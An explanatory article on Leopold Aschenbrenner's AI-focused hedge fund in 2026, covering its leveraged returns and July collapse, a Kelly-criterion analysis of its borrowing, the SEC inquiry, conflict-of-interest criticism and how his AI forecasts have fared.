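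There is also reason to doubt that investors' capital ever reached $45 billion. A 439% gain would turn the reported $3 billion at the start of the year into about $16 billion. For the total to reach $45 billion, investors would have had to add more than $5 billion even if all of it arrived on 1 January, and nearly $20 billion if it arrived at the end of May. The main fund had raised only $1.76 billion in total by 10 March.

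Faber called it a $24 billion fund on the morning of the sale. One of Son's sources said about two-thirds of its holdings that week were in listed stocks. Two-thirds of $24 billion is $16 billion, the size of the portfolio Citadel bought, so the $24 billion was probably the fund's total holdings at the time, including those bought with loans. The percentages are more reliable than any of these totals.

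### Returns by date of investment

An investor's result depended heavily on when the money went in.

| Date of investment | Value of $100 at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2024 | at least $360 |
| 1 January 2026 | $178 |
| End of May 2026 | $48 |
| End of June 2026 | $33 |

The May row uses the reported gain of about 270% for the first five months, which turned $100 into $370. By the end of July, the $370 had fallen to $178, a loss of 52%. If the 270% was before fees, the loss was slightly smaller.

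A fund can therefore be up for the year while its investors as a group are down. Suppose investors had $3 billion in the fund on 1 January and added $5 billion at the end of May. By the end of July, the first sum would have grown to about $5.3 billion and the second would have shrunk to $2.4 billion. The two would total $7.7 billion, less than the original $8 billion. The actual result depends on how much money arrived after the $1.76 billion recorded in March, because the later money missed some or all of the gains and took the full July loss.

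Jane Street said the July losses had left its stake in the fund flat for the year but still up since it first invested (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). If it had invested everything before 2026, its stake should have been up by about 80%. If it had first invested in 2026, being flat for the year would also mean being flat overall. Unless its terms differed from other investors', it must have invested before 2026 and then added much more after prices had risen.

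Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, and another part came from bad bets on Asian stocks. The firm could absorb the loss because it had made more than $40 billion in net trading revenue so far that year.

### "You never go full Kelly"

Cliff Asness, whose firm AQR Capital Management manages about $254 billion, gave The Free Press a four-word verdict on the collapse, or rather a five-word one: "You never go full Kelly." The Free Press explained the phrase as seeking the highest possible return with no regard for risk. The Kelly rule is more exact than that. It gives the leverage at which wealth grows fastest over the long run:

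leverage = expected excess return ÷ variance

The excess return is what the portfolio earns above cash in a year. The variance is the square of its volatility, which measures how widely its yearly returns vary. If the portfolio has expected excess return *m* and volatility *s* before leverage, then with leverage *L* its long-run growth rate exceeds that of cash by *Lm* − *L*²*s*²/2. Doubling the leverage doubles the first term but quadruples the second. The second term reflects how hard it is to recover from losses. For example, a fund that loses half its money has to double what is left to recover its loss.

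Assume an excess return of 40% and volatility of 50%. The Kelly leverage is 0.40 ÷ 0.25, or 1.6.

| Leverage | Long-run growth above cash, per year |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24% |
| 1.6 | 32% |
| 3.0 | 7.5% |
| 3.2 | 0% |
| 4.0 | −40% |

At leverage of 3.2, twice the Kelly level, the investor takes large risks and does no better in the long run than by holding cash. Half the Kelly level gives three-quarters of the extra growth over cash with half the volatility, which is why many who use the rule bet less than the full amount. On these assumptions, leverage of three to four times was well above the full Kelly level.

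The fund's own inputs are unknown. With the same volatility, an investor who expected to earn 75% a year above cash would get a Kelly leverage of 3, and someone as confident about AI as Aschenbrenner might well have expected that much. But the formula relies on the investor's forecast, so an overconfident investor will borrow too much. It also assumes that the investor can adjust positions at market prices, whereas Aschenbrenner had to accept a discount of more than 10%.

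Jerry Diao, who runs a coaching firm for Wall Street, told CNBC that many people had thought such a collapse was only a matter of time. He was speaking in hindsight, but the investment bank Jefferies had earlier declined to become a prime broker to the fund because of concerns about its hedging, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

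### August to November 2026

The fund was investing again within about a week. The Next Web's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* reported a new $400 million bet in early August, though CNBC later reported that the fund returned to public markets in September.

On 24 August, news broke that the SEC had subpoenaed major Wall Street banks for information about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) noted in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that such an inquiry can end without enforcement action and does not mean the fund is the focus of an investigation. The fund replied that it would cooperate, and that regulators could be expected to look closely at any high-profile fund with large gains or losses.

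The new portfolio was concentrated in SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company. The fund held more than $440 million of it on 30 September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The next largest shareholdings in the 13F were CleanSpark at $39 million, IREN at $21 million, Bitdeer at $20 million and Fermi at $11 million. The fund also held calls on Nebius, Sandisk, Bloom and a fund of memory stocks. The 13F total was a small fraction of June's $20.24 billion, mostly because of the sale to Citadel, so the drop does not measure the fund's investment return.

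AI stocks fell again in October. SharonAI lost 58%, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them that month, or roughly 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. The filing doesn't show whether it kept them, or how much it lost on its call options. Without loans, the fund couldn't be forced to sell by a lender.

Aschenbrenner gave investors the third-quarter results in a letter of more than 160 pages dated 24 November. The fund had lost 65% after fees in the quarter but was up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, so it had gained about 6% in August and September combined. These figures do not include October's falls. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund was not borrowing, shorting or taking new money, and was looking for a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner summed up the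 new policy as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." But he was about as enthusiastic as in the letter of 24 July, and wrote that potential returns were the highest in the fund's lifetime.

By then the fund's largest private holding had become a listed stock. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on 18 November, and they closed their first day of trading at $97.17. A week later they traded as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reported that about 70% of the portfolio was in listed stocks and 30% in private companies after the listing, roughly the reverse of the split in August. Anthropic's listing may account for much of that change. Aschenbrenner said the fund might sell some of its Anthropic shares, but that he would make the company its largest position even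 if he were starting again.

The *Financial Times* reported in November that Aschenbrenner had also talked to prime brokers and investors about a relaunch, with leverage and possibly new money in 2027. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending after July, but he was talking to Jefferies, and the fund was working with a smaller broker, Clear Street. None of these plans was final, and in his letter he said only that the fund might borrow again at lower levels than before. The firm had grown from eight employees to about 30.

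How safe that would be depends on what the fund owns. At leverage of 1.5, a portfolio has to fall by two-thirds to wipe out the investors' money, compared with one-third at leverage of 3. SharonAI, the largest shareholding in the September filing, fell by about 63% between the end of September and mid-November.

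## Criticism of profiting from the prediction, and what the returns show

By October 2025, long before the fund lost money, some of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues at OpenAI were questioning his reasons for running it. The fund had by then reported a 47% gain for the first half of that year.

### Conflict of interest

Aschenbrenner urges the US government to prepare for a fast AI race with China, and he owns assets that would gain from one. Philipp Dubach argued in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) that this advocacy can move markets in the fund's favour. For example, Aschenbrenner's call for a national AI project favours bets on American power companies and defence contractors. Dubach noted that financial analysts normally have to disclose such interests, but that the rules don't cover essays.

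The former colleagues were harsher. One told Goldman that Aschenbrenner either no longer took the existential risk from AI seriously or was "arguably being disingenuous". Another said many people accept his arguments but disapprove of raising money on AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified".

His friend Sholto Douglas replied by imagining Aschenbrenner's own answer, "literally putting my money where my mouth is". There is little evidence of how much money that is. A spokesperson said that almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in the fund, but gave no amount. If that was still true in July 2026, he lost about two-thirds of his wealth when his clients took their losses, which makes it hard to argue that his optimism is insincere. But a large stake also gives him a stronger motive to talk up AI, and the firm takes a share of its clients' profits without repaying a share of their losses.

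Aschenbrenner has repeated a friend's joke that the firm is a perfect hedge for him, because the fund gains if AGI arrives this decade and his labour loses value. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the fund may do badly, but he is in his twenties and would still have years to earn from his work. He gave better evidence of his sincerity before the fund existed when, by his own account, he gave up close to $1 million of OpenAI equity because he would not sign a departure agreement that barred him from criticising the company.

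Aschenbrenner's disclosure partly answers the criticism. He announced the fund when he published the essay and gave both the same name, so an attentive reader knew he hoped to profit. But readers can't tell what he owns when he makes a forecast. The fund's 13F total fell from $20.24 billion in June 2026 to $1.58 billion in September. Beren (2026) warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that this might not be a retreat from AI. The September filing covered less than a sixth of the roughly $10 billion fund and left out Anthropic, its largest private holding.

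The conflict is clearest in the investor letter of 24 November. Aschenbrenner praised Anthropic at its offer price and said the fund might sell some of its shares. Dina reported that a stock analyst then posted what appeared to be the full letter online. *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家* (黃, 2026) reports that the copy contains a forecast that Anthropic's annual revenue rate could pass $640 billion by the end of 2027, though nobody has confirmed that the copy is genuine. If it is, a very optimistic forecast about the fund's main holding reached the public while the fund was considering a sale. In Aschenbrenner's defence, he wrote the letter for his own investors and told them about the holding and the possible sale.

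There is little sign that Aschenbrenner's political advocacy made the fund money. Dubach found that by May 2026 the government had not merged the AI developers into a national project or spent trillions on one, and that it had loosened export controls on chips. If Aschenbrenner's public profile raised the fund's returns, it more likely did so by influencing other investors.

### Copying the fund's filings

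Investors who buy whatever a famous manager discloses push up the price of shares he already owns. BitcoinMiningStock described the fund's filings as "read religiously" by a meaningful portion of AI investors. In 2026 the trading platform Autopilot introduced a feature that let users copy the positions in those filings, according to Hedgeweek.

Hedgeweek also reported that shares of T1 Energy, a renewable energy manufacturer, rose more than 20% in one session in May 2026 after investors learned that the fund had taken a position. This is a single case, and it drew attention because the rise was so large. A proper test, which nobody appears to have published, would take every company the fund newly disclosed, compare its price change on the day of disclosure with those of similar companies, and check whether any gain lasted.

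The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In January 2025, AI shares fell after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Graham Duncan, the fund's adviser, told Goldman that a major technology fund had reportedly held off selling because an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

Copying by other investors can't explain much of the fund's largest gains. The fund's filing for March 2026, which Bankless noted was late, showed more puts than calls on Micron, so it gave followers little reason to buy the stock. Yet by the end of June, Micron was one of the fund's two largest holdings. Followers could more easily have moved the share prices of small companies such as T1 Energy.

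A manager who wanted to exploit his followers would sell to them after a disclosure. The fund sold some Core Scientific shares the day after it disclosed its stake but soon bought far more, so that episode doesn't fit the pattern.

Publicity also hurt the fund in July, when its filings helped rivals guess which stocks to short. Aschenbrenner compared that month's trading to a bank run, conceding that trading against stocks associated with the fund added to its losses. He does not seem to have replied to the claim that followers had earlier pushed up the prices of its holdings.

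### Financing the race

Some of the strongest objections come from people who worry about AI safety, including members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. A former strategist in the movement told Goldman that promoting a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". The strategist added that investing at the scale of Aschenbrenner's fund means "you're meaningfully providing capital".

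Whether that is true depends on what the fund buys. When it buys existing shares on an exchange, the money goes to the seller, not the company. The company benefits only if the purchase raises its share price, which lets it raise money on better terms. For example, to raise $1 billion, a company must issue 50 million new shares at $20 each, but only about 45 million at $22. This matters most for businesses that need a lot of outside money, such as bitcoin miners converting their sites for AI.

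A private company that sells new shares to a fund can spend the money on chips and staff, so the strategist's claim fits the Anthropic stake better than the listed holdings. However, the fund may have bought some or all of that stake from earlier shareholders. Even if it bought only new shares, the stake's estimated value of $5 billion would equal only about 6% of the $81.3 billion that, according to 黃, Anthropic raised in its November share offering.

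Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worries more about the essay than the fund. He told Goldman that people who want to accelerate AI whatever the consequences would use the essay to support their case, whether or not Aschenbrenner agrees with them.

An early critic of the fund on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise thought the essay's influence on governments mattered more. The critic objected to the fund because Aschenbrenner and his backers would earn more if AI advanced faster, even at the expense of safety, but softened after reading the essay more closely. In it, Aschenbrenner argues that a close race would probably end badly. He wants the United States to protect its lead by securing its research against theft, and then to use the lead to make time for safety work.

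Other forum users defended the fund. One replied that buying shares in large listed companies has little effect on them, and that short positions might discourage wasteful investment. The fund's profits could also pay for safety work if AI advanced quickly, when that work would be most urgent. Another user thought such defences would be stronger if Aschenbrenner had said he planned to use the profits that way. He doesn't appear to have answered the critics on the forum.

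#### The comparison with FTX

After the July losses, some forum users compared the fund with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder financed Aschenbrenner's first employer. They argued that people had again trusted a confident young man with very little experience managing money.

Others rejected the comparison, pointing out that Aschenbrenner had started his own fund with money from investors outside the movement, and that anyone who had invested at the start of the year was still well ahead. One thought the lenders had acted early enough, since the fund still had assets after repaying them.

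The comparison with FTX is fair as a complaint about inexperience and weak controls. A former OpenAI colleague told Goldman in 2025 that they would not invest with someone so young without "really strong governance". The fund hired a chief compliance officer, Kimberly Summe, during 2026, but in November it was still looking for a chief risk officer, four months after it needed one. But customers' money went missing at FTX, and the forum users did not accuse Situational Awareness of anything similar. Its investors chose a hedge fund with a $5 million minimum and lost money on its trades.

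### How the investment forecasts have fared

Dubach graded the essay's dated predictions using evidence up to 21 May 2026. In March 2026, a forum user had Anthropic's model Claude check the main claims against web sources, with two rounds of criticism by Google's Gemini. The results depend on how each scorer read the essay, since Aschenbrenner gave few probabilities for his forecasts. The table adds figures from late 2026.

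| Forecast | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 | Anthropic alone had committed about $900 billion to computing and infrastructure, spread over several years (黃) | Spending is on the scale he expected; no full-year total yet |
| Electricity limits the growth of AI | Waits of up to six years for large gas turbines; data centres' grid demand up 22% in 2025 (Dubach) | Supported as of May 2026 |
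| A large technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026 | Anthropic's revenue ran at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third | Missed the date |

Aschenbrenner correctly forecast that power would be the bottleneck, but he was too optimistic about how quickly new gas plants could relieve it. He expected a plant to take two years to build, which is impossible for a buyer who waits six years for a turbine.

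The forum user called revenue the clearest miss in the scorecard, while a commenter thought being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad. The table's figures for Anthropic come from its reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter. At the same growth rate, its revenue would reach an annual pace of about $100 billion in the fourth quarter, roughly half a year late. Aschenbrenner was writing about established technology giants, though, not companies like Anthropic. According to Dubach, Google had not reached the mark by May either.

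Anthropic's revenue would have to grow much faster to meet the forecast in the leaked letter. If it kept growing by 47% a quarter, annualized revenue would be about $466 billion in the last quarter of 2027, well short of the $640 billion forecast. Growth had already slowed since the second quarter.

### Forecasting skill and investment returns

A fund's return depends on more than its forecasts. Roughly:

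fund return ≈ leverage × (general rise in AI stocks + extra gain from picking better ones) − cost of borrowing

Ignoring interest, a fund that resets its leverage to 3 every month needs its holdings to rise only about 85% in six months to return 439%. Micron and Sandisk both rose far more than that between March and June alone. The fund's actual leverage over those months is not public, so outsiders can't work out how much of the 439% came from choosing the right stocks.

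Choosing memory stocks may well have taken skill, but the choice departed from the essay, so it provides little evidence about the essay's forecasts. Luck is also hard to rule out. His Intel calls gained after the US government bought a stake in the company and Nvidia invested $5 billion, and it is unclear whether he foresaw the government's support.

Aschenbrenner's many positions also provided few separate tests of his judgement, because most of them depended on the same AI spending. One forum user argued that almost anyone who borrowed heavily to buy AI stocks after the release of ChatGPT would have made spectacular gains for a while.

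Dubach also judged the essay by trades that Aschenbrenner had described to Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. He counted Nvidia's rise as a success and said a bet on much higher interest rates had not paid off. But the trades Aschenbrenner described are a poor guide to what the fund earned. In March 2026, for instance, the fund held puts on Nvidia.

An investor can also lose money on a correct forecast. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $65 and then recovers to $110. Someone who bought at $100 without borrowing gains 10%, while someone with threefold leverage loses everything before the recovery. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* makes this argument about July, when the construction boom Aschenbrenner had predicted was under way and some of his stocks recovered soon after he had to sell them.

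That account is too generous to Aschenbrenner's forecasts. The Decoder also reported that investors sold because they doubted that the enormous spending on AI would pay off, and his revenue forecast was the one running late. The July losses are therefore weak evidence against his predictions about construction and electricity, but they fit the view that he was too confident about how soon the spending would earn a return.

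In the November letter, Aschenbrenner wrote that within a year either the fund or the market would prove badly wrong. A year of share prices may not show which was wrong, because if AI stocks rise together again, the fund will profit whether or not superintelligence is any closer.
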